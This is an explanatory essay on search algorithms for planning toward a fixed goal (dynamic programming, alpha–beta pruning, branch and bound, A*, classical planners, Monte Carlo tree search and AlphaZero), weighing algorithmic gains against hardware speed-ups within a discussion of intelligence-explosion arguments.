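# Efficient search and optimisation for planning toward a fixed goal, and whether better algorithms can outpace faster hardware

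## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

In computer science, planning is the problem of choosing actions that achieve a stated goal. Examples include choosing moves in chess, ordering the stops on a delivery route and scheduling machines in a factory. Many planning programs work by search, which means they generate candidate plans, score them against the goal and keep the best one. How good that plan is depends partly on how much computing the program can do and partly on how much of it the algorithm wastes.

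People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much weight to give better algorithms and faster hardware. One position is that much better search algorithms remain to be found, that they are probably simple, and that finding one could bring a larger gain than years of hardware progress.

### Goals, plans and search spaces

A *fixed goal* is an objective that the planner is given, can use to score every plan, and does not change. "Visit these forty towns by the shortest route" is a fixed goal, but "Keep the customers happy" is not one until somebody supplies a way to score it. A *plan* is a sequence of actions or a rule for choosing them. Games need a rule because the right move depends on the opponent's reply. The *search space* is the set of all plans the planner could consider, and the *branching factor* is the number of options at each step. With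 b options at each of d steps, the search space contains bᵈ plans.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes optimisation as hitting a narrow target in a space of possible plans. The higher the score a plan must reach, the fewer plans qualify and the smaller the target. Two planners may hit the same target using very different amounts of computation, and the more efficient planner is the one that uses less.

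We measure an algorithm's work in *compute*, the number of elementary operations it uses. The most important property of an algorithm is usually how its compute grows with the size of the problem. In the classic textbook *Computers and Intractability*, Garey and Johnson (1979) define an algorithm's running time, for each input size, as the most time it needs on any problem of that size. This is *worst-case running time*, and an algorithm may do much better on the inputs it gets in practice. Their example is the simplex method for linear programming (choosing the best values for many quantities under linear constraints), which has an exponential worst case but an impressive record of running quickly in practice. They add that few algorithms with an exponential worst case run so well in practice.

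*Description length* is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements an algorithm in a fixed programming language. It is not necessarily related to speed. For example, a program that tries every plan and keeps the best takes only a few lines of code, but on a large problem it would take too long to finish in practice.

### What a faster computer buys

If a plan has twenty steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checks 10⁹ plans a second needs 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to check them all. Hardware 1,000 times faster cuts this to a little over three years, which is a real improvement if twenty steps are enough. But in the original 3,200 years, the faster machine can check 10²³ plans, which covers plans of twenty-three steps, only three more than before.

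If each step of a plan has b options, a computer s times faster extends an exhaustive search by log(s)/log(b) steps, however long the plan was. For large problems, exhaustive search is beyond any hardware. *Intractability*, a chapter of Princeton's online textbook on algorithms, describes a brute-force search for the shortest tour of 1,000 cities in which every electron in the universe works as a supercomputer for the life of the universe. The chapter's figures give a total of about 10¹⁰⁸ operations, but 1,000 cities can be ordered in far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways.

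Exhaustive search is the bad case, though. Garey and Johnson calculated how the largest problem solvable in an hour changes when the computer becomes 1,000 times faster, for algorithms whose running time grows at different rates with problem size n:

| Running time grows as | Largest solvable problem becomes |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger |
| n² | 31.6 times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger |
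| n⁵ | 3.98 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | larger by 9.97 |
| 3ⁿ | larger by 6.29 |

The first four rows show *polynomial* growth and the last two show *exponential* growth. Faster hardware multiplies the size of problem that can be solved when growth is polynomial, but only adds to it when growth is exponential. The value of faster hardware therefore depends on the algorithm, and a better algorithm can make the next computer more useful.

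### What a better algorithm buys

An algorithm can improve in its constant factor or in its growth rate. A constant factor is a multiplier that stays the same at every problem size. If a programmer finds a way to score each plan with a thousandth of the operations, the twenty-step search runs 1,000 times faster and gains the same three steps as it did from the faster computer. Such improvements can be worth a lot of money, but they have the same effect as faster hardware.

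A change in growth rate has a different effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a method finds the best plan after examining only the square root of the number of plans. The twenty-step problem would then take 10¹⁰ examinations instead of 10²⁰, or ten seconds at the old speed. In 3,200 years, the same machine could solve a forty-step problem.

Growth rates also matter on easier problems. OpenDSA's *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?*, a page in an open online textbook, compares an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. At n = 1,024, the first takes 1,048,576 steps and the second takes 10,240, about a hundredth as many. Switching to the second algorithm is better than buying a computer ten times faster for any problem larger than 58. Below that size, the faster computer is the better choice. Small problems can also reverse the ranking of algorithms. Garey and Johnson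 point out that an algorithm taking 2ⁿ steps is faster than one taking n⁵ for every n up to 20.

*Algorithmic progress* is a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same result on the same hardware. A common measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which compute would have to grow for the old algorithm to match the new one. For the square-root method, this gain is 10¹⁰ on a twenty-step problem but 10⁵ on a ten-step problem. The gain therefore needs a *reference level*, the performance, problem size or amount of compute used for the comparison. Without one, "a million times more efficient" could mean a saving of the same factor at every problem size, or a gain that grows with problem size and was measured at a convenient one.

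Garey and Johnson also write that most exponential algorithms are variations on exhaustive search, and that achieving polynomial growth generally requires some deeper insight into the structure of the problem. When they wrote, nobody had found such an insight for the touring problem or for hundreds of others of equivalent difficulty, and most researchers conjectured that none existed.

### Two kinds of hardware growth

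"Hardware scaling" can also mean two things: engineers making chips that perform more operations per second or per dollar, or a user buying more chips or renting them for longer. Both raise the compute available to a planner, but on different timescales. Yudkowsky reports doubling times of one to three years for various measures of chip performance and price. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, takes ten to thirty years. A user with enough money and access to enough existing machines can get the same increase as soon as they sign a contract.

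Yudkowsky keeps the two apart because he is interested in an AI that uses its gains to improve itself further. For such an AI, the speed of a return matters more than its size, so an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year is far worse than one that returns a tenth of a percent every hour. By this measure, changes to the AI's own code rank first, rented computing power second, and new chip factories last. This is why he insists that his views do not rest on Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

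### Where the argument comes from

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010), a short conference paper from the same institute, is the clearest early statement of the claim about simplicity. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked to what extent efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as results in physics do, and to what extent they must be a conglomerate of special-case solutions. They call this the intelligibility of intelligence. At one end they put John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who guessed that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". At the other they put the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who pictured the mind as a Swiss army knife.

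They argue that many disputes about the future of AI come down, at least in part, to different estimates of this one quantity. In their view, the more intelligible intelligence is, the more one should expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough rather than from added hardware or accumulated tricks, and the less warning there will be. If the knowledge comes from neuroscience, it should allow brain-inspired AI before whole-brain emulation. AIs that surpass humans should have a large advantage in designing still better algorithms, so growth past the human level may be rather sudden. More hopefully, people might understand such systems well enough to build AIs that are demonstrably safe far above the human level. If intelligibility is low, one should instead expect gradual progress with black-box technologies that copy heuristics from the brain and are too complicated for proofs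 or advance control.

These claims are conditional, and the authors hold them more firmly than their estimate of intelligibility. They say only that the evidence, which ranges from animal brains to the record of AI research, "modestly" favours a high value, and they call it "extremely preliminary". People in their circle still hold this view. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the If Anyone Builds It website, holds that intelligence is intelligible in principle and that this is not especially hard to judge. It also concedes that nobody has the relevant science today, and compares present AI to alchemy.

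The claim about size comes from Yudkowsky's 2013 report, which starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky asks about the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much further ability an AI gains by using its problem-solving ability to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, which is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction in a pile of uranium grows exponentially if k is above one and dies out if k is below one.

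He describes three cases. If k is below one, most search spaces are exponentially large, so w units of work yield an improvement of only about log(w), and self-improvement gradually stops. This applies the reasoning of the ten-option example to the search for better AI. If k is slightly above one, AI adds to growth much as human researchers do in the world economy. If k is far above one, self-improvement becomes a runaway process.

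Yudkowsky argues for the third. His main evidence against the first is that, during human evolution, brains did not have to grow exponentially to produce large gains in ability. He attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms rather than to the fourfold difference in brain size. He also claims that in any field of computing where visible capabilities are improving, one is usually better off running modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one, and he cites computer chess as a definite case.

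He assigns high probability to an intelligence explosion, but grants that his model yields only "vague qualitative predictions", with no date or rate. He sketches a programme for turning the argument into explicit growth curves and leaves it as an open problem. He also expects no strong data on some questions, including how much an AI project would gain from smarter researchers compared with a thousand times more computing power. That question is close to whether better algorithms can outpace faster hardware.

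Economists have since taken up the modelling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

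### The argument as five premises

The argument about search is narrower than the one about an intelligence explosion, because it does not need a machine that improves itself. A human could find the better algorithm. None of these authors sets it out in exactly this form, and the following is a reconstruction:

1. A planner that searches more effectively for a fixed goal finds better plans, as the goal scores them.
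2. Methods that reach the same result can differ enormously in the compute they need.
3. Large improvements on present methods remain to be found.
4. Efficient methods are usually simple, so somebody may find one suddenly.
5. The resulting gain can exceed what hardware gives in the same period.

Premise 2 generalises the arithmetic above. It could be true even if the best methods were already in use, which premise 3 denies. Yudkowsky supports premise 3 by arguing that human thinking falls far short of optimal design, which leaves clear room for improvement. Past algorithmic gains, which Katja Grace surveyed in six domains, are another possible source of evidence.

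Premise 4 comes from Salamon and colleagues. "Simple" most naturally means that the algorithm has a short description length. "Suddenly" adds a separate claim, since a short algorithm might still take decades to find, or might emerge through small refinements that look simple only after someone has tidied them up. A reader who rejects premise 4 can still accept the other premises and expect large but gradual gains.

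The meaning of premise 5 depends on whether hardware grows through better chips or through more machines. An algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000 matches ten to thirty years of chip improvement at the rates Yudkowsky quotes. If a rival can rent 1,000 times more machines next month, the same algorithm gives its owner a month's lead and saves the cost of renting those machines.

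## Search methods that rule out plans without examining them

By the early 1960s, researchers had good evidence for premise 2, that methods reaching the same result can differ enormously in compute. Dynamic programming, alpha–beta pruning and branch and bound all find a plan as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, often with a tiny fraction of the work. They are *exact* methods, meaning that they skip a plan only when it provably cannot beat one they have kept. Each method relies on a different structure in the problem to prove this, and saves little when that structure is missing.

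### Dynamic programming

Suppose a factory machine makes one of ten products each day for twenty days. Each day's profit depends on the product and on the cost of switching from the previous day's product. There are 10²⁰ possible schedules. On the morning of day 15, the only past choice that affects future profit is what the machine made on day 14. Two schedules with the same product on day 14 therefore have the same options from then on. The planner can drop whichever has earned less so far, without examining the million ways to complete it over the remaining six days.

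*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) attributes the amount of computation in exhaustive search to "a demand for too much information". A decision-maker needs only a rule that gives the best decision in the current *state*, which is the information about the past that affects the future, and does not need the whole sequence of decisions in advance. Under Bellman's *principle of optimality*, whatever the first decision in a best plan was, the remaining decisions must be a best plan from the resulting state.

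Let p be the state, Tₖ(p) the state that option k leads to, and fₙ(p) the best score obtainable from p in n steps. If the goal scores only the final state, Bellman's recursion is

fₙ(p) = maxₖ fₙ₋₁(Tₖ(p))

If each step also earns a profit rₖ(p), as in the factory, that profit goes inside the maximum:

fₙ(p) = maxₖ [rₖ(p) + fₙ₋₁(Tₖ(p))]

The planner starts from the last day. For each of the ten products the machine might have made on day 19, it compares the ten options for day 20 and stores the best result, which takes 100 calculations. It then does the same for day 19, adding each option's profit to the result stored for that option. Working back to day 1 takes about 2,000 calculations instead of 10²⁰. At 10⁹ calculations a second, that is two microseconds rather than 3,200 years. Doubling the schedule to forty days only doubles the number of calculations, to about 4,000.

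The recursion also handles chance. If an option can lead to several states with known probabilities, the planner averages their values before taking the maximum. In one of Bellman's examples, a fragile machine can dig in either of two gold mines, and each dig may wreck it. The recursion shows that the better choice is the mine with the higher ratio of expected gold from the next dig to the probability of wrecking the machine. Bellman warns that this simple rule fails in more complicated problems.

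### The travelling salesman problem and the explosion of states

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns home. The possible ways to finish a partial tour depend on which cities it has visited and where it ends, but not on the order of the visits. For example, home–A–B–C and home–B–A–C leave the same cities to visit from the same place. If the first route is 12 km and the second is 15 km, no tour that begins with the second can be the shortest.

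Held and Karp (1961), in *A dynamic programming approach to sequencing problems*, and independently Bellman (1962), in *Dynamic programming treatment of the travelling salesman problem*, built an algorithm on this idea. Let f(S, k) be the length of the shortest route that starts at home, visits every city in the set S and ends at city k. Slides from the University of Southern Denmark write the recursion as

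f(S, k) = min over j of [f(S without k, j) + distance from j to k]

where j runs over the other cities in S. The algorithm calculates f for every set of one city, then every set of two, and so on, and finally adds the trip home. MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* gives about n·2ⁿ states for n cities, with up to n previous cities to compare for each, so the running time grows as n²·2ⁿ. An exhaustive search has (n−1)! tours to check. For 20 cities, that is roughly 4 × 10⁸ steps against 1.2 × 10¹⁷ tours, or less than half a second against almost four years at 10⁹ a second.

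The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of cities. On the same machine, 40 cities would take 20 days and need a table of about 4 × 10¹³ entries, and 60 cities would take 130,000 years. Each extra city slightly more than doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast cannot handle one more city in the same time. Bellman wrote in 1962 that the method could solve problems of up to 17 cities. This was a useful advance at the time, since he described integer-programming experiments that had produced no results with ten. Held and Karp said that direct dynamic programming was not practical for large problems.

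The factory problem was easy because the planner needed to know only one fact about the past. If it had to track ten machines, each set up for one of ten products, there would be 10¹⁰ possible states for each day. In the extreme case, where every detail of the past matters, no two partial plans reach the same state, so dynamic programming does as much work as exhaustive search.

### Alpha–beta pruning

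Chess has far too many positions to store in a table. *Alpha–beta pruning* instead uses the fact that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the planner. In the small game below, the planner chooses a move, the opponent chooses one of three replies, and the game ends with a score that the planner wants to be high and the opponent wants low.

| Planner's move | Score after each reply |
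|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 8 |
| B | 3, 6, 9 |
| C | 4, 6, 8 |

A move is worth its lowest score, because the opponent will pick that reply. A is therefore worth 5, B is worth 3 and C is worth 4, and the planner should play A. An exhaustive search examines all nine final positions (the *leaves* of the tree of moves) to find this out. Alpha–beta takes them from left to right:

1. It examines all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees a score of 5.
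2. It examines the first reply to B, which scores 3. B is now worth at most 3, whatever the other replies lead to, so the search abandons B.
3. It examines the first reply to C, which scores 4, and abandons C for the same reason.

The search finds the same move with the same value after examining five leaves. In deeper trees, it tracks *alpha*, the score the planner can already guarantee, and *beta*, the score the opponent can already limit the planner to. It stops examining a position as soon as alpha is at least as large as beta.

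Now suppose the program considers the moves in the order B, C, A and takes each row of scores from right to left. It has to reach the last reply to B to establish that B is worth 3. None of C's scores is 3 or lower, so the program has to examine all of them. It then has to examine all of A's, which means it examines all nine leaves.

In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed the best case, in which the program always tries the best move first. To prove the value of a position, the search must show that the planner can get at least that much. This takes one move at each of the planner's turns, but every reply at each of the opponent's. It must also show that the opponent can hold the planner to that value, which takes every move by the planner but only one reply to each. With b options per turn and d turns, the two proofs use b^⌊d/2⌋ and b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves, where the brackets mean rounding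 down and rounding up. They have one leaf in common, so the total is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

For the small game this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Chess has an average branching factor of about 35. A search eight *plies* deep (a ply is one move by one player) has about 2.3 × 10¹² leaves, and alpha–beta examines about 3 million of them in the best case. The compute-equivalent gain is about 750,000, or nearly 20 doublings of hardware. At the one to three years per doubling that Yudkowsky quotes, those doublings would take 20 to 60 years.

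### Getting the moves in the right order

A program cannot always try the best move first, because it searches in order to find that move, but in practice programs get close to this best case with a technique called *iterative deepening*. The program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and stores the best move it finds in each position. At every new depth it tries the stored move first. The shallow searches add little to the total work, because each is several times smaller than the next.

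Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested the move ordering of three tournament programs, one each for chess, Othello and checkers. Among the positions each program abandoned, they counted how often the first move tried was enough to justify doing so. The rate was above 90 to 95 percent in positions the program searched deeply. Near the leaves, where there is no stored move to use, it was roughly 90 percent for chess and checkers and 75 percent for Othello. Most positions in a search are near the leaves, so some waste remained. They also collected earlier reports on four chess programs, whose searches were 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum size. Even at 2.2 times the minimum, a program loses only about one of the 20 doublings.

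The usual minimum overstates how much search is needed, because several moves may be good enough to justify abandoning a position, and one of them may need a much smaller search than the others. A series of checks, for example, needs less search because it leaves the opponent few legal replies. Standard alpha–beta stops at the first move that works, without looking for one that needs less search. Calculating the true minimum takes far too much compute, but Plaat and colleagues showed that it is significantly smaller than the usual figure. They concluded that game programs were less efficient than most people believed, and used what they had learned to reduce the search further.

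Knuth and Moore's bound also applies only to programs that search every line to the same depth. A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it uses a heuristic to score the positions where it stops. Alpha–beta chooses the same move as an exhaustive search with that heuristic, even when the heuristic leads to a mistake. Programs that use estimates to search some lines less deeply than others can examine fewer positions than the bound, but they are no longer guaranteed to choose the same move as the exhaustive search.

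### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* is for problems without an opponent, such as tours, schedules and budgets. *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound* (Cook, 2012) describes it as repeatedly splitting the set of plans into smaller groups and calculating a *bound* for each. When the planner wants a high score, the bound is a number that no plan in the group can exceed. If the bound is no higher than the score of the best plan found so far, the search drops the whole group.

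Bounds often come from a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem with one rule removed. Every legal plan is still allowed, so the relaxation's best score is at least as high as the best legal score.

Take a hiker who can carry 10 kg and wants to pack the most valuable load:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 kg | 40 | 10 |
| Q | 5 kg | 40 | 8 |
| R | 6 kg | 42 | 7 |
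| S | 4 kg | 12 | 3 |

This is a *knapsack problem*. There are 16 possible packings, counting those that are too heavy. The rule to remove is that items must stay whole. If the hiker may cut items up, the best packing is easy to find: take the items in order of value per kilogram and cut the last one to fit. Branch and bound then goes as follows:

| Group of packings | Best load if items can be cut | Bound | Next step |
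|---|---|---|---|
| All | P, Q and a sixth of R | 87 | Split on R |
| With R | R and P | 82 | No item is cut, so keep this load as the best so far |
| Without R | P, Q and a quarter of S | 83 | Might beat 82, so split on S |
| Without R, with S | S, P and two fifths of Q | 68 | Drop |
| Without R or S | P and Q | 80 | Drop |

Five easy calculations prove that R and P, worth 82 together, are the best load. A hiker who packed whole items in order of value per kilogram would have taken P and Q, worth 80. If S had been worth 8 instead of 12, the bound without R would have been 82, and the search could have dropped all eight packings without R at once. The amount of work saved therefore depends on how close the relaxation comes to the real problem.

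The groups of plans that branch and bound rules out can be very small. Suppose there are 41 items, each weighing 2 kg and worth 2, and the hiker can carry 41 kg. The best load is 20 items, worth 40. The relaxation adds half of another item and gives a bound of 41 until the search has either packed 21 items, which is too many, or excluded 21. Branch and bound with this relaxation therefore has to rule out about 5 × 10¹¹ groups to cover 2.2 × 10¹² packings, an average of about four packings per group. But a person who notices that every load has an even weight can lower the limit to 40 kg, and the relaxation then gives the answer immediately. Modern solvers automatically derive extra constraints of this kind, called cutting planes.

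Dynamic programming also makes this problem easy. Each state records only which items are left to consider and how many kilograms are free, so there are fewer than 2,000 states. If the weights were in milligrams with no common factor, the table of states could become a million times larger, but the relaxation would be as easy to calculate as before.

Unlike alpha–beta, branch and bound has no general formula for how much work it saves. UC Irvine's *Exact TSP algorithm*, a lecture on the travelling salesman problem, notes that practical methods without guaranteed time bounds can be faster than methods that have them, and calls closing this gap between theory and practice a big open problem. *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023) describes the version of branch and bound that these two researchers published in 1960 as still the only available method for general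 mixed-integer linear programs, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers.

### Hardware doublings and the branching factor

By the formula in the previous section, each doubling of hardware speed lets an exhaustive search look log 2 / log b steps further ahead, where b is the number of options per step. That is 0.30 of a step with ten options and 0.19 with 35, roughly the number in chess, so an exhaustive chess search needs about five doublings for each extra ply.

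A better algorithm can lower the *effective branching factor*. This is the number b* for which b* multiplied by itself d times gives the number of leaves that the algorithm actually examines. The compute-equivalent gain is then (b/b*)ᵈ, or d × log₂(b/b*) hardware doublings. If b* stays about the same as the search gets deeper, every extra step makes the algorithm worth more doublings. For alpha–beta in the best case, b* approaches the square root of b, which is about 5.9 in chess:

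| Depth in plies | Leaves, exhaustive search | Leaves, alpha–beta at best | Gain in hardware doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10³ | 9 |
| 8 | 2.3 × 10¹² | 3.0 × 10⁶ | 20 |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 30 |
| 16 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹² | 40 |

Small reductions in the branching factor also compound. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so programs store their results to avoid searching it twice, which is a partial use of dynamic programming. Plaat and colleagues found that this reduces the effective branching factor by only 10 to 20 percent. A reduction of 14 percent per ply shrinks the search by a factor of 3.9 over nine plies and 9.6 over fifteen. They measured a factor of 4 for chess at nine plies and 9 for checkers at fifteen.

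The gain in chess again depends on the reference level. At eight plies, switching to alpha–beta saves 20 doublings. With the old budget of 2.3 × 10¹² leaves, alpha–beta can search about 15 plies deep, a depth that exhaustive search would need about 36 more doublings to reach. Both figures are correct, but the larger one is measured against an exhaustive search that nobody would have run.

Hardware can keep doubling in speed after a program has taken the one-time gain from alpha–beta. Knuth and Moore's bound rules out another saving of the same kind for programs that search every line to a fixed depth. But with alpha–beta, each doubling of hardware speed adds about 0.39 of a ply instead of 0.19. The change is greater in the factory problem, where dynamic programming lets each doubling of hardware speed double the length of schedule that the planner can handle. Without it, a doubling added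 less than a third of a day.

### How short the methods are

Dynamic programming for a goal that scores the final state takes a few lines:

```
best(state, n):
    if n = 0: return score(state)
    if (state, n) is in table: return table[state, n]
    v = max over options k of best(next(state, k), n - 1)
    table[state, n] = v
    return v
```

Without the two lines that read and write the table, this is an exhaustive search. Alpha–beta is about as short. Here the score is always from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, so it changes sign at each ply:

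```
value(position, depth, alpha, beta):
    if depth = 0 or the game is over: return score(position)
    for each legal move:
        v = -value(position after move, depth - 1, -beta, -alpha)
        alpha = max(alpha, v)
        if alpha >= beta: return alpha
    return alpha
```

Deleting the line that compares alpha with beta turns it back into an exhaustive search. At 35 options and eight plies, that line can be worth nearly 20 hardware doublings. Branch and bound needs a little more bookkeeping:

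```
best = no plan, worth minus infinity
groups = {all plans}
while groups is not empty:
    remove a group G from groups
    x = best solution to the relaxation of G, if there is one
    if x exists and is worth more than best:
        if x is a legal plan: best = x
        else: split G and add the parts to groups
```

These programs leave out some of the work. Somebody has to choose the state, order the moves or find a good relaxation, and the program that solves the relaxation may be much longer than the eight lines that use it.

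The methods are short, but they were also hard to find. John McCarthy, quoted on the ChessProgramming.org page *Alpha Beta*, said that alpha–beta characterises human play, yet early chess programmers, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, did not notice it. Branch and bound was developed over several years. According to Cook, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a 49-city tour in 1954 and knew how to calculate bounds, but did not apply them to smaller and smaller groups of tours. Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne described all the components in 1957 but did not turn them into an automatic procedure. Willard Eastman produced such a procedure for the travelling salesman problem in his 1958 thesis, and Land and Doig produced one for general problems in 1960, working on desk calculators because they had no access to a computer.

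## Search guided by estimates of a plan's value

Exact methods skip a plan only when there is proof that it can be skipped. Planners often have only weaker evidence in the form of a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how good a partial plan is or how far it is from the goal. A planner can use a heuristic to decide which plans to examine first, which can save a great deal of work with no loss of quality. It can also use the estimate in place of the part of a plan it has no time to examine, but then the estimate's errors affect the decision.

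### A* and estimates that are never too high

A* (pronounced "A-star") finds the cheapest route from a start state to a goal state. For each state n that it has reached, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route to n found so far, and the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal. A* keeps a list of the states it has reached. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f off the list and *expands* it, which means adding that state's neighbours to the list. It stops when it takes the goal off the list.

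Suppose a robot is crossing a large tiled floor, moving one tile at a time in four directions. The goal G is five tiles east of the start S, behind a wall three tiles long. The heuristic is the number of steps the robot would need if there were no wall. Each number below is the f of that tile, and # marks the wall:

```
11   9   9   9   9   9   9
 9   7   7   7   #   9   9
 7   S   5   5   #   9   G
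 9   7   7   7   #   9   9
11   9   9   9   9   9   9
```

The shortest route round the wall takes nine steps. With h set to zero, A* expands tiles in order of distance from the start, so it expands all 134 tiles within eight steps before it takes the goal off the list. With the heuristic, it expands the ten tiles whose f is below 9. If it then breaks ties in favour of the lowest h, it expands five more. Without the wall, the counts would be 41 with h set to zero and 5 with the heuristic.

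A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost is *admissible*, and it guarantees that A* returns an optimal plan. For example, if the cheapest plan costs 9, A* cannot stop with a plan that costs 11. Until A* has followed the cheapest plan to its end, some state on that plan is still on the list. A* has already found the cheapest route to the first such state, and h does not overestimate the cost from there, so the state's f is at most 9. A* always takes the state with the lowest f first, so it takes this one before a goal with an f of 11.

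f(n) is a lower bound on the cost of every plan that passes through n, and A* uses it much as branch and bound uses a relaxation. The guarantee fails if h can be too high, because A* may then leave a state on the best plan unexpanded. Programmers sometimes accept this to find a plan sooner. In *weighted A\**, they multiply an admissible h by a factor such as 1.5, which usually makes the search much faster and limits the plan's cost to 1.5 times the optimum. Programmers also commonly give up optimality to save memory, because A* has to store every state it has reached.

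### Heuristics that planners derive automatically

*Classical planners* are programs that derive a heuristic automatically from a formal description of any planning problem, so nobody has to think of a simplification such as ignoring a wall. The description gives the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. For each action, it lists the facts the action needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false (the *delete list*). A planner gets an easier problem by ignoring the delete lists, so that once a fact becomes true, it stays true.

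A truck in Paris must deliver one package to London and bring another back. The real plan has six actions: load the first package, drive to London, unload it, load the second package, drive back and unload. Without delete lists, the truck is still in Paris after driving to London, so it can unload the second package in Paris without driving back. This *relaxed plan* has five actions, and the planner uses 5 as its estimate.

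Every real plan also works in the relaxed problem, so the shortest relaxed plan gives an admissible estimate. But finding the shortest one is hard. The planner FF, which Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) describe in *The FF Planning System*, uses a relaxed plan that it can find quickly, even if it isn't the shortest. Its estimate can therefore be too high, and FF does not guarantee optimal plans.

FF also searches more greedily than A*. *The Metric-FF Planning System*, a later paper on an extension of FF to numerical quantities, describes the procedure. FF searches outwards from the current state until it finds any state with a lower estimate, adds the actions that lead there to its plan, and repeats from the new state. It never revises those actions, so it can get stuck in a dead end. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The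 estimate can fail to reflect this, because in the relaxed problem a box that moves also stays where it was. FF still outperformed every other fully automatic system at the international planning competition in 2000.

Later planners kept the relaxation and added to it. Fast Downward, described in Helmert's *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2006), has become a framework for combining different heuristics and search methods, including A* with admissible heuristics. Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal used it to build LAMA, which combines FF's kind of estimate with a count of *landmarks*, facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as the package being in the truck. After finding one plan, LAMA keeps searching for better ones.

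### Monte Carlo tree search

A chess program can get a rough score for a position by counting pieces. Go has no comparably simple formula, and it was in Go that *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) first became prominent. MCTS builds a tree of positions and estimates the value of each one by averaging the results of many trials. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a loop that adds one position per trial:

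1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not visited before.
2. Evaluation: it estimates the value of that position. The original method was a *playout*, which finishes the game with random moves and records who won.
3. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the average of every position on the path.

The most widely used version, UCT, selects the move with the highest value of

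Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average result after the move, n is the number of trials that have tried the move, N is the number that have reached the position before it, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The square root is large for moves that the program has rarely tried, so it acts as a bonus for exploring them.

Suppose 100 trials have passed through a position. Move A has an average result of 0.60 over 80 trials, and move B has 0.50 over 20. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next trial tries B. With c = 0.2, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.60, so the next trial tries A. Over many trials, the tree grows much deeper below promising moves than elsewhere.

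Unlike alpha–beta, UCT neglects moves without proving that they are bad. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2006 that UCT identifies the best move if it runs for long enough. A year later, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed that, in the worst case, the time required can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### AlphaZero's trained evaluator

Random playouts are a crude way to judge a position. If the player to move has one winning reply among thirty, most playouts will miss it and the position will look bad. In 2017 DeepMind replaced playouts with a neural network in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

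The network takes the board as input. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, it produces an estimate v of the position's value and a *policy prior*, which assigns each legal move a probability. AlphaZero uses v where the older method used a playout. The prior P of each move goes into the selection formula, which becomes

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

If two untried moves have priors of 0.5 and 0.01, the first gets fifty times the exploration bonus of the second. The program can therefore leave most legal moves unsearched for a long time without proof that they are bad.

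AlphaZero's network starts with random weights and learns only from games AlphaZero plays against itself. AlphaZero chooses every move with a tree search. The search usually picks better moves than the network's prior would, so training adjusts the prior towards the search's choices. Training also adjusts v towards the final result of each game. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger.

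### Exchanging training for search

A program like AlphaZero can use compute to train its network in advance or to search at each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well one substitutes for the other. He used Hex, a game where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because he could adjust its difficulty by changing the board size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and played them against each other. All the training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

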